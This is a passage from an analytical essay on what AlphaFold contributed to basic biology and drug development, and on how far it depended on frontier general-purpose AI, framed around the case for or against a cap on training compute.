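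### Two discoveries that depended on a prediction

Counts like these can't show whether a prediction was decisive for a particular discovery. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg fuse. Working with zebrafish, her laboratory found a protein on the egg called Bouncer and showed that fertilisation fails without it, but could not tell how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold then predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose structure nobody had solved and which nobody had connected with reproduction. AlphaFold led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that attaches to Bouncer. The team confirmed this in the laboratory and published the finding in *Cell* in 2024 as *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*.

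Biologists would probably have found Tmem81 without AlphaFold, by disabling the genes for sperm proteins one at a time and checking which animals became infertile. But that is slow when there are many candidates and no reason to suspect this one, and it would not have shown that the three proteins work together. The prediction probably saved years, though the team still needed experiments to show that the complex exists.

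The other case is the membrane protein whose structure Lupas and colleagues solved with an AlphaFold prediction after almost a decade of failure. Their alternatives were to grow new crystals containing heavy atoms, which can reveal the missing phases, or to wait for someone to solve the structure of a closely related protein, but neither looked likely to work soon. AlphaFold's contribution is clearer here than in the fertilisation work because the data stayed the same and only the starting model changed. The gain was smaller, though, because it was one structure and not a new explanation of a biological process.

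### How far the second premise holds for basic science

AlphaFold's most certain contribution is the structures it predicts. Mohnen and Gans cite an estimate that, before AlphaFold 2, experiments had resolved only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and that about a quarter of human proteins had no structural data. In their sample of proteins from many species, AlphaFold predicts on average 87% of a protein's amino acids well enough for researchers to rely on the path of the backbone.

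This coverage would have been very hard to get by experiment. From 2000 to 2017, the US Protein Structure Initiative tried to solve structures on an industrial scale. It obtained a structure for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected, at $66,000 to $138,000 for each success. Mohnen and Gans sort the SwissProt proteins into about 127,000 families, of which some 102,000 still had no experimental structure in 2025. At the same prices, solving one structure for each of those families would cost $7 billion to $14 billion, and the low success rate suggests that many would remain unsolved at any price. Predictions are less reliable than experimental structures, so each is worth less, but the computing behind them cost only a tiny fraction of what the experiments would.

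This evidence is enough to support premise 2 in the sense that the weak conclusion requires. AlphaFold gave biologists a resource they could not otherwise have had, experimenters use it routinely, and at least a few discoveries depended on it. The premise is much less secure if "major" means that biology as a whole now advances faster. Nearly all the evidence compares some proteins or researchers with others, so it can show that researchers shifted their attention but not that total research output grew. The best field-wide counts, of experimental structures and of structural biologists' publications, have hardly changed.

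## What AlphaFold changed in drug development

When AlphaFold 2 won its contest in 2020, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, predicted it would change medicine as well as research. By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. This is weak evidence against Lupas's prediction, because most drugs take 10 to 15 years to develop. Whether premise 2 holds for medicine depends on how much of that process a protein structure can speed up or improve, and on whether there are early signs that it does.

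### From target to approved drug

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein, called the target, and change what it does. To choose a target, biologists have to show that a protein plays a part in a disease, for example by disabling its gene in cells or animals. Knowing an unfamiliar protein's structure can help them work out what it does and whether it has a pocket that a small molecule could fit into.

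Chemists then look for a molecule that binds. If they have a structure, they can simulate how well many candidates fit the pocket and test only the best in the laboratory, a method called virtual screening. The first molecules they find often bind too weakly or also bind to other proteins, so the chemists modify them over many rounds. Hill and Stein explain that structures guide this work too, because chemists can see how a molecule sits in the pocket and which changes might improve the fit. AlphaFold 3 is the only version of AlphaFold that can predict how a drug sits in the pocket, and it is unreliable for unfamiliar molecules.

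The next step is to study, mostly in animals, how the body absorbs the drug and breaks it down, and whether the drug is toxic. The target's structure helps little here, because the answers depend mainly on other proteins and organs. All the work before human trials often takes three to six years. The trials then have three phases, for which AIAIAI.FYI gives these typical figures, citing the FDA:

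| Phase | Participants | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. Industry surveys usually put the phase 3 success rate at more than half, which would raise the overall figure to about one in eight. On either estimate, companies spend much of their money on drugs that fail. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2.6 billion for developing a drug.

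### Why drugs fail in trials

A wrong structure rarely causes a drug to fail in trials, because chemists would usually notice the problem years earlier. Before a drug reaches patients, chemists have confirmed in the laboratory that it binds to its target. If a wrong structure had misled them, the molecule would probably not have bound, and they would have dropped it.

The remaining risks come mostly from human biology. Even a drug designed from a perfect structure may block its target completely and still not help, because the target matters less in patients than it did in mice. The drug may also harm the liver, or never reach the diseased tissue in sufficient amounts. Phase 2, in which two thirds of drugs fail, is usually the first trial that can show whether acting on the target helps patients. Bilodeau mentions a drug for the nerve disease ALS, identified by Verge Genomics with AI, that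 did not get beyond an early trial.

Still, a molecule's design can greatly affect trial results, and structures help with design. Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill that the FDA approved in 2022, and zasocitinib, a newer pill from the Japanese company Takeda, both block an enzyme called TYK2. In a trial that compared the two, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, versus 14% on Sotyktu, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). BioPharma Dive reports that zasocitinib's inventors had long argued that it was more selective, so patients could safely take higher doses. Since both drugs have the same target, the advantage must come from the molecule or its dose.

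### How much time a faster step saves

Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years and that six months of this, or 5%, go into getting the target's structure. If AlphaFold provides the structure instantly, the drug takes nine and a half years. In general, if a process takes time *T*, and a step that makes up a share *s* of it becomes *k* times as fast, the new total is:

*T*′ = *T* × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

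With *s* = 0.05, a tenfold speed-up saves about 164 days, and making the step instant saves only 18 more. Further improvements to an already fast step therefore save little time.

Better predictions may also speed up the design of the molecule. If that step takes two and a half years and also becomes instant, the total falls to seven years. That would be a big improvement, but it is far more than anyone has achieved, because chemists still have to make and test the molecules. To halve the total, AI would have to remove five years of work, which would be hard without shorter trials.

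The time saved can also be zero. Hill and Stein note that biologists have often studied a protein's structure and its role in disease in parallel. If the disease research takes longer, getting the structure sooner doesn't speed up the drug's development.

They connect this problem to the economist Jones's (2025) argument that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how much more productive it makes them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. The first two correspond roughly to *s* and *k* in the formula. The bottleneck is the remaining share, 1 − *s*, which takes as long as before however good the AI becomes.

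The formula leaves out failure, and a higher success rate could be worth much more than a faster start. If half of drugs passed phase 2 instead of a third, and nothing else changed, about 50% more of the drugs entering trials would be approved. The formula also applies only if the company would have developed the drug anyway. If nobody could solve a protein's structure, a prediction might lead chemists to start a project they would otherwise not have considered. AlphaFold's largest benefits to medicine would therefore probably come from better molecules and new targets rather than from time saved on structures.

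### Drug experiments on newly predicted proteins

Hill and Stein tested whether chemists have begun to work on new targets. They again compared previously solved proteins with newly predicted ones, but counted entries in ChEMBL instead of papers. ChEMBL is a public database with more than 24 million measurements of how individual compounds act on their targets. Such measurements are among the first steps in finding a drug.

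They found no significant change. Measurements on the newly predicted proteins rose by 2% relative to the others, but the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. The same method had shown a 22% increase in basic research, and an increase of that size in drug experiments would fall within this interval, so the result rules out a very large early shift but not a moderate one.

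The estimate is noisy because chemists concentrate on very few proteins. The serotonin transporter, which many antidepressants act on, has 16,113 measurements. Only 0.4% of the proteins without an experimental structure had any measurements from 2017 to 2020, so a few active projects can move the average.

ChEMBL's curators also take most of their data from published papers and patents, while drug companies do much of this testing in private. A company that found a promising new target through AlphaFold would have good reason to keep it secret, so the missing experiments may be the ones that AlphaFold affected most. Hill and Stein date each measurement by its paper or patent and stop at 2024, so publication delays exclude many experiments that chemists did in 2023 or 2024. Their comparison would also miss any help AlphaFold gave chemists in making better drugs against familiar targets, because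 it can only detect a shift towards new proteins.

If the lack of a shift is real, one explanation is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of most proteins that matter for drugs. Hill and Stein doubt this, citing a US National Institutes of Health programme's estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. But some of the proteins without an approved drug may have had an experimental structure for years, so these figures don't show how many structures were missing.

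Hill and Stein's other explanation is that companies need more than a structure to start a drug project. They also want evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and biologists knew little about most of the proteins that gained a structure. This explanation seems more likely, and it fits the growth in disease research on these proteins by 2024. If that research identifies good targets, drug experiments should follow after a delay, though Hill and Stein call this prediction speculative.

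### Patents and clinical citations

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson looked for downstream effects in patents and clinical articles. They found that patents cited papers building on AlphaFold 36.8% more than other structural biology papers. The increase was 34.2% for laboratories that adopted AlphaFold and 22.6% for individual researchers. These effects are large but based on small numbers, since only 100 patents cited papers that cite AlphaFold directly. Patents also tended to cite the earliest AlphaFold publications rather than later applications, so some of the patents may cover prediction software rather than drugs.

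The clinical results are less consistent. A paper in AlphaFold's citation network was about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to receive a citation from a clinical article, but this difference came entirely from papers that build on AlphaFold indirectly. The researchers and laboratories that adopted AlphaFold had no significant increase in clinical citations. If AlphaFold had made their work more useful to doctors, those citations should have risen. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson suggest that many of these adopters do basic research, which clinical articles seldom cite.

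Their raw counts are also mixed. Papers that cite AlphaFold directly received about 9 clinical citations per 1,000 papers, compared with 21 for papers citing other leading work in structural biology. Papers linked indirectly to AlphaFold received 25 per 1,000, compared with 16 for papers linked indirectly to the other work. Researchers who adopted AlphaFold were 9.3% more likely to produce work relevant to disease, but individual papers linked to AlphaFold were no more likely than others to be about disease.

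Citations are a weak measure of medical progress, because doctors who cite a structural study may only be explaining how a disease works, and most patents never lead to a product. In *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, Richardson (2026) calls the overall effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed", and adds that other advances in structural biology often had a similar effect. He suggests that five years may be too short for applications to appear, or that AlphaFold may help with too small a part of drug development. The effect should grow in the next few years if the first explanation is right, but it may stay modest if the second is.

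### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, is making the most direct attempt to develop medicines with AlphaFold. It signed research agreements with the drug companies Novartis and Eli Lilly in 2024. It also designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases, and hopes to license them to other companies after early trials, as Fortune (2025) reported.

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs presented IsoDDE, a set of models that goes beyond structure prediction. The company said that understanding structures had not been enough to design drugs by computer, because chemists also need to predict other properties, such as how strongly a molecule binds. It was promoting a successor to AlphaFold 3, so it had a reason to stress the older model's limits. But results from CASP16 support its claim, since giving teams the experimental structures did not help them predict binding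 strength.

Isomorphic reported improvements on several of AlphaFold 3's weaknesses:

- **Unfamiliar molecules.** IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the complexes in Runs N' Poses that least resemble the training data.
- **Hidden pockets.** Some pockets only open when a molecule binds. IsoDDE correctly predicted one in NKG2D, a protein on immune cells, where AlphaFold 3 failed.
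- **Antibodies.** In a test on 334 difficult complexes, IsoDDE made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2.
- **Binding strength.** Its estimates were more accurate than those of the best physics-based simulations, and took much less time and money.

If these results hold up, IsoDDE should be considerably more useful to chemists than AlphaFold 3. But the figures are the company's own, and outsiders can't run the model to check them. They also concern the stage before human trials. A model that accurately predicts how a molecule binds could reduce the number of compounds chemists make, and perhaps lead them to more selective drugs, but they can't use it to find out whether they have chosen the right target.

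Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in its first outside funding round in April 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). A few days later, it announced a partnership with the drug company MSD that will combine MSD's data with IsoDDE for cancer research (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). The size of these investments shows that people expect large profits from the technology, but it doesn't show that the drugs work.

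Isomorphic has not yet begun a clinical trial. Clinical Trials Arena reported that in July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said it was hiring trial staff and preparing to dose its first patients. Sixteen months later, when it announced the $5 billion round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results and described trials as still ahead. The wait may have nothing to do with model quality, because a company also needs safety data from animals and a regulator's permission before giving a new drug to people. If a first trial starts in 2027 and the drug goes through three phases of typical length without pauses, the last trial would end between about 2029 and 2034.

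### The AI-assisted drugs furthest along

Other companies are far ahead of Isomorphic in the clinic, but AlphaFold had little or no visible part in their leading drugs:

| Drug | Disease | Stage in late 2026 | What AI did | AlphaFold's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | psoriasis | FDA review | helped assess compounds | none in finding the compound |
| Rentosertib | idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | phase 3 | proposed the target and the molecule | unclear |
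| GB-0895 | severe asthma | phase 3 | improved an antibody | unclear |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, with an FDA decision due in mid-March 2027. The biotechnology company Nimbus discovered it and later sold it to Takeda. In two large trials, 69 to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat apremilast, an older pill.

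AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning. Simulations of binding start from a structure of the target, so structural biology probably contributed. But Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, before DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, and TYK2 was already a well-known target. Peter Tummino, who leads research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

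AI had a larger role in rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico credits generative AI with proposing both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. A lead investigator on the drug's trial said nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. In the trial, which had 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20.3. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and only some of the patients received the highest dose.

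The larger trial has only just begun. Insilico Medicine announced it in July (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and reported the first dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The trial will follow about 320 patients in China for a year, with the main results due around October 2029. A success would be good evidence that AI can find new targets, which could reduce failures more than better structures would. It would not be clear evidence for AlphaFold, because generative AI in drug discovery covers many methods that don't predict protein structures.

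GB-0895, from Generate Biomedicines, is an antibody injected every six months. It blocks TSLP, a protein involved in asthma. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body. A structure predictor could have helped improve the binding, but it is unclear whether one did. The company plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029.

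AI-assisted drugs as a group have done better than other drugs in phase 1, though Bilodeau warns that the advantage may not last into later trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and AI may be better at designing molecules with drug-like properties than at choosing targets. The companies may also have picked targets already known to be fairly safe. Too few AI-assisted drugs have reached late trials so far to show whether they succeed more often overall.

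### No effect, or too early to tell

So far, we can learn almost nothing about AlphaFold from the lack of an approved drug. A company that chose a target in July 2021, when DeepMind published its first predictions, would normally have an approved drug between 2031 and 2036. Even at the exceptional speed of saquinavir, the HIV drug that took six years from structure to approval, approval would not come until 2027.

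Any effect of AlphaFold should appear sooner in early drug experiments, which are the best place to look for one now. The main difficulty there is missing and noisy data. A few more years of ChEMBL entries would help, but drug companies' own records of which structures they used would help more, because those records would include unpublished projects and work on familiar targets.

Even with more time, AlphaFold alone will not greatly shorten drug development, because it can only speed up finding structures and the work that depends on them, and clinical trials will still take years. It could still have a large effect on medicine if it leads to drugs that work better, or to drugs against proteins that companies used to ignore. There are plausible reasons to expect both, but no clinical evidence yet.

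Premise 2 is still a forecast for medicine. AlphaFold's value to basic science is enough to support the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion requires narrow models to deliver much of what AI could do for patients, and AlphaFold is not yet a precedent for that. Isomorphic's first phase 2 results will be a better test, but they are unlikely to arrive before 2028.

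## What AlphaFold owed to general AI development

AlphaFold came from a company that wanted to build general AI, which seems to count against premise 3, that AlphaFold did not depend on frontier general-purpose AI. Its developers took ideas, chips, money and staff from general AI development, but they used no frontier model. A compute cap would stop frontier models directly, while its effect on those other inputs would be indirect and harder to predict.

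### Ideas from translation and image recognition

Attention, the operation at the centre of AlphaFold 2, came from machine translation. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a network built mainly out of attention and designed to translate text. DeepMind took the exercise of filling in hidden letters from BERT, a 2018 Google language model. Other techniques came from research on images. Jumper and colleagues liken recycling to methods in computer vision, and self-distillation to "noisy student" training, which Google researchers had developed to classify images. The diffusion method in AlphaFold 3 became practical in 2020, when researchers at Berkeley used it to generate images.

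None of this took frontier-scale compute. The largest model in the transformer paper trained on eight GPUs for three and a half days and used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of AlphaFold 2's training compute. BERT used roughly a tenth of AlphaFold 2's compute. Any cap on training compute that allowed AlphaFold would have allowed both. Google also had commercial reasons to fund the research, because it runs a translation service and a search engine.

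In an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis said that narrow systems can use the general algorithms that researchers develop on the way to AGI. But outsiders can only use those algorithms if the researchers publish them, as they did with the transformer and BERT. In 2025, DeepMind began holding back some generative AI papers for six months so that competitors could not benefit, according to a Financial Times report cited by Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. An outside team that starts a narrow project today may therefore learn less from frontier laboratories than it would have in 2018, even without a cap.

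### Google's chips, money and staff

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on TPUs, chips that Google designed before the language-model boom to run neural networks in its own products. AlphaFold did not need the faster chips that the boom later funded. At 30% utilisation, 100 Nvidia V100 GPUs, which date from 2017, could do the calculations for AlphaFold 2's training run in about nine days and those for AlphaFold 3's in about four months.

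Google's computers made more difference after training than during it. DeepMind had planned a server where biologists would submit sequences one at a time. Hassabis told Abram that in a 2021 meeting he worked out on his phone that the company could instead predict the structure of every known protein within a year. He assumed ten seconds per protein. At that rate, 63 machines could process 200 million proteins in a year, though it would take about 380 machines running at the speed of a V100. That is a small job for Google but a very large one for a university laboratory.

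Google's hardware probably mattered less for inventing AlphaFold than for building the free database that most biologists use. RoseTTAFold, an academic program published in July 2021, the same month as the AlphaFold 2 paper, needed about ten minutes per protein on a video-game graphics card, after a 90-minute search. At that speed, running the network on 200 million proteins would take 1,000 such cards almost four years, not counting the searches. That month, RoseTTAFold's developers presented models of one large family of receptors and of 693 parts of human proteins, most of them linked to disease, while DeepMind published 365,000 structures.

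DeepMind also had to pay AlphaFold's researchers for several years with no product in sight. Dubach points out in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, an essay on the costs of the chatbot boom, that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google because Google promised to let it concentrate on research, and that Google's search advertising then funded the work. Hassabis said in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that the work before CASP14 took five or six years. That may be an overestimate, because he told Abram that the signal to turn to science was the March 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and CASP14 began only four years later.

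The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 34 authors, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on machine translation and a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Andrew Senior, the project's first leader, came from audio processing. Jumper, by contrast, had a doctorate in theoretical chemistry, and Hassabis put him in charge six months after he finished it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Few universities could have kept a group with this mix of skills on one problem for years.

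### Why AlphaFold 2 could not have used a frontier model

DeepMind finished AlphaFold 2 before companies began to spend heavily on language models:

| Date | Protein structure | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | Google publishes the transformer |
| 2018 | the first AlphaFold wins CASP13 | Google publishes BERT |
| May–July 2020 | AlphaFold 2 competes at CASP14 | OpenAI publishes GPT-3 |
| July 2021 | DeepMind publishes AlphaFold 2's method, code and first predictions | |
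| November 2022 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | | GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which cost an estimated $78 million and $191 million to train |
| May 2024 | DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs publish AlphaFold 3 | |

Dubach estimates that GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 100 times as much as AlphaFold 2. OpenAI published GPT-3 while CASP14 was running. AlphaFold 2 contains no part of a large language model and was not trained on the output of one. Its developers wrote their code without AI assistants, since GitHub Copilot, the first widely used one, came out in 2021. AlphaFold 3 appeared after the language model boom had begun, and its developers may have used AI coding assistants, but its published method does not use a language model either.

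Premise 3 is therefore true as worded, but it would be false if it meant that AlphaFold owed nothing to people trying to build general AI.

### Whether academic groups would have got there

If universities would soon have produced something as good as AlphaFold 2, it matters little that DeepMind's money came from general AI. Academic groups already had the main biological idea, which was to search for paired mutations. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the computational biologist couteiral, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, dates this search to 1994 and credits Chris Sander, Debora Marks and David Jones with developing the idea in the 2010s.

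But these groups were slow to adopt deep learning. Some used neural networks, but they first reduced the alignment to statistics of their own design, so the network could not learn which features mattered. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, one of the strongest in the field, published its first real deep-learning method, trRosetta, in 2019, after the first AlphaFold had won CASP13. Competition also slowed progress, because groups kept their improvements secret until the next contest and several often had to discover the same thing separately.

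The Baker laboratory's next program, RoseTTAFold, is the best evidence on how fast academics could catch up. Baker's group came second at CASP14, with a summed score of 92.1 to AlphaFold 2's 244.0, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. At the previous contest, DeepMind had led by only 68.3 to 48.2 on the harder proteins, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. DeepMind's lead grew even though its rivals had two years to learn from the first AlphaFold.

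DeepMind outlined its method at the CASP14 conference in late 2020 but did not publish a paper until July 2021. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built RoseTTAFold from that outline. They knew, for example, that DeepMind's network used attention and took the alignment directly as input, and that DeepMind trained the whole system at once, from sequence to structure.

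They tried many ways of combining these features. The best design added a third track, which works on three-dimensional coordinates alongside the sequences and distances, whereas AlphaFold 2 uses coordinates only at the end. On 15 May 2021, less than six months after DeepMind announced its result, RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test that uses new structures as experimenters submit them. Over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins, though AlphaFold 2 was not in the test.

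On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but clearly more accurate than every other method. Crystallographers used its predictions to solve four structures for which molecular replacement had failed. trRosetta's predictions had not been good enough for any of the four. RoseTTAFold could also predict how two or three proteins fit together, although Baek's team had trained it only on single proteins.

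Baek and colleagues suggest that limited hardware may explain part of the remaining gap. Their GPUs had too little memory to train on whole large proteins, so they used pieces totaling 260 amino acids. Piece size can't be the main reason, because DeepMind also began training on pieces of 256. The limit on the size of network Baek's team could try may have mattered more. DeepMind also reported using several GPUs for days on a single contest prediction, while RoseTTAFold made one pass through its network.

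RoseTTAFold shows that a university could nearly match AlphaFold 2 without Google's computers, but not that a university would have invented the method. Baker's group, which built RoseTTAFold, had been far behind a few months earlier with much the same data. The main change was that the group had since learned that such accuracy was possible and roughly how DeepMind had reached it.

The history of AlphaFold 3 is similar. DeepMind and Isomorphic published a detailed description in May 2024 but did not release the code at first. Within a year, several groups had built versions that couteiral considers about 90% as good. Isomorphic has revealed much less about IsoDDE, and couteiral expects the whole field to slow down as companies keep their methods secret.

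Any estimate of how long the invention itself would have taken is a matter of judgement. After CASP13, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that if progress continued at the new pace, the average GDT_TS might reach about 85 after two more contests, in 2022. He saw no real reason to expect this without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 already had a median of 92.4 in 2020. AlQuraishi's trend also included DeepMind's first entry and would have been flatter without it.

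On the other hand, transformers were spreading through every branch of AI, and somebody would probably have applied them to alignments before long. A delay of three to six years seems plausible, which would mean reaching AlphaFold 2's accuracy between 2023 and 2026. A longer delay is also possible, since structure prediction had hardly improved between 2000 and 2010.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

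DeepMind no longer has a team that works on AlphaFold, the Financial Times reported on 29 July 2026. Over the previous year, DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors to Gemini-based projects, enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs. Nearly a quarter had left the company. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* gives the fullest summary of the report, and PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* gives its date.

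Nolan cites a higher figure from the firm Zeki Data, which found that 13 of 29 authors on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left. The paper has 34 authors, so Zeki must have excluded some. The Financial Times counted only full-time DeepMind staff and may have included authors on other AlphaFold papers.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, told the newspaper that for nine years the strategy had been to give each project one concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems meant to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate parts of their work.

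Early in 2026 Jumper and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold developer, joined a Google team that was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. In June Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, and Adler and Alexander Pritzel, another core member of the AlphaFold team, followed. They may still work on biology there. Anthropic has not said what Jumper will do, but it paid $400 million in stock for a small biotechnology company in April and sells a version of its AI for drug discovery.

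The scientists quoted in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* think the team had finished its work. Moult, the co-founder of CASP, says DeepMind picked the problem because it offered a clean test of success, which DeepMind then passed. He doubts that the break-up will hold the field back, because other groups now do the work. Marks, whose own group helped lay the foundations for AlphaFold, says she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" A DeepMind spokesperson said that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

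The timing fits this explanation fairly well, since DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and people who moved in the following year had just completed a major version. But it doesn't explain moves to coding assistants, which, unlike enzyme design and genomics, are not a natural next step after protein structure. There was also a commercial motive, as Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little revenue.

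### Whether the frontier race crowds out narrow science

Some people argue more broadly that competition over general-purpose models takes researchers, chips and attention away from projects like AlphaFold. If they are right, a cap could return some of these to science. Their best-known source is Hassabis. He told The Guardian that he would have preferred to leave AI in the laboratory for longer, in an interview that Crouse (2025) covered in August 2025 in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. Abram later read the rest of the remark back to him: "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that."

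Hassabis confirmed the sentiment. He said that ideally the world's best scientists would have built AGI together, the way physicists collaborate at CERN, even if that took one or two decades longer. In his view, narrow systems would have brought cures, materials and energy sources in the meantime. Instead, ChatGPT's success set off a "ferocious" commercial race.

But Hassabis also said that he is still building narrow systems, and he listed advantages of the race: progress is faster, the public gets used to AI gradually, and millions of users find faults that a laboratory would miss. His preferred plan still ends in AGI. His remarks are therefore evidence that the race has a downside for narrow science, but not that he would support a permanent limit.

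Dubach makes the full case for crowding out. He estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost somewhat less than $1 million, and couteiral puts the cost at only about $80,000 in 2026 prices. Dubach compares his figure with the $2.3 billion OpenAI spent running its models in 2024, or about $6 million a day. He concludes that AI for science is short of people and attention, and that a lack of money never held it back.

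These figures also weaken one part of the crowding-out claim. If a system like AlphaFold takes so little compute to train, a chip shortage can hardly be preventing the next one. A small university group may struggle to rent the newest GPUs when large companies have bought most of them, but a project of AlphaFold's size could use older ones.

The claim about crowding out is stronger when applied to people. Dubach considers the objection that the boom has also drawn many more engineers into AI, and replies that they learn to tune chatbots, which is no use for folding proteins. Dubach is probably wrong that the skills don't transfer, because AlphaFold's own developers have moved between fields. Senior moved to proteins from audio processing, and Jumper and Adler moved from proteins to coding assistants. But if the same people can do both jobs, companies that build frontier models compete with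 science for them, which makes Dubach more likely to be right about crowding out.

The staffing data are mixed. According to Zeki's data, 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Current and former employees told Nolan that work on Gemini had displaced open-ended research. Yet in the same year DeepMind gained specialists in machine learning for science and lost specialists in language models, the opposite of what we would expect if language models were simply crowding out science. Dubach notes that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2023, up from 20% two decades earlier, but a comparison over such a long period doesn't show how much the race since ChatGPT has contributed.

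Nobody has measured how many narrow projects researchers would have started without the race, which is the most relevant quantity. Jumper's move to a coding team is a clear case of a leading scientist leaving biology for general AI, at least for a few months. Showing that science has lost much would require many more such cases, and evidence that the scientists had good projects to return to.

### What a cap would remove and what it might release

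A cap on frontier models would have had little direct effect on AlphaFold, and the same is probably true of a future project of its size. AlphaFold's ideas came from small experiments, which any plausible cap would allow. Chips might improve more slowly if demand fell, but existing chips are more than fast enough. Developers would lose any help that more capable general-purpose models could have given, for example in writing code. A cap at today's level would still leave them current models, and couteiral recalls the jolt when general-purpose models first became good enough to trust with real programming work.

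It is harder to say who would pay for this work under a permanent cap. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI, and a cap might have made the company much less attractive to Google. Investors have since put billions of dollars into Isomorphic Labs, which shows that they will pay for narrow models when they expect to sell drugs, but AlphaFold had no such product in 2016.

Fortune reports that Hassabis considers commercial success vital if DeepMind is to keep AlphaFold free. But search advertising first paid for AlphaFold, and a cap on training would not have reduced that income. Under a cap, basic research like this would need either a company with a patient owner and profits from elsewhere, or a government or charity willing to pay a large team for years.

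In return, a cap might free researchers for other work, though not automatically. Companies that could no longer train larger models would still compete to sell the ones they have, and might hire more researchers to get better results from the permitted compute. Researchers would also have to care less about pay than they do now, or company pay would have to fall, because universities can't match it.

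Moving even a small share of AI companies' researchers and engineers to science could make a difference. Zeki counts 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten large AI companies. If 1% of them moved, about 200 people could form six teams as large as the author list of the AlphaFold 2 paper. They would still need problems as well suited to AI as protein structure was.

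## Why few other sciences have had an AlphaFold

Premise 4 is that science can make other large gains the way it got AlphaFold. Since CASP14, researchers have trained narrow models to forecast the weather, interpret DNA, propose new materials and predict how cells respond to interventions. The weather models have clearly succeeded and the DNA models have partly succeeded, but the materials and cell models have so far been disappointing. None of them used anywhere near frontier compute, so compute is unlikely to explain the differences. Data and the ease of checking an answer explain much more.

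### What made protein structure a good problem

Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, his Nobel lecture, named three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI:

- a massive space of possible answers
- a clear objective to optimise
- a lot of data, or an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

The board game Go meets the third condition through a simulator, because a program given the rules can generate as many games as needed by playing against itself. Nobody had a good enough simulator for proteins, so DeepMind needed data.

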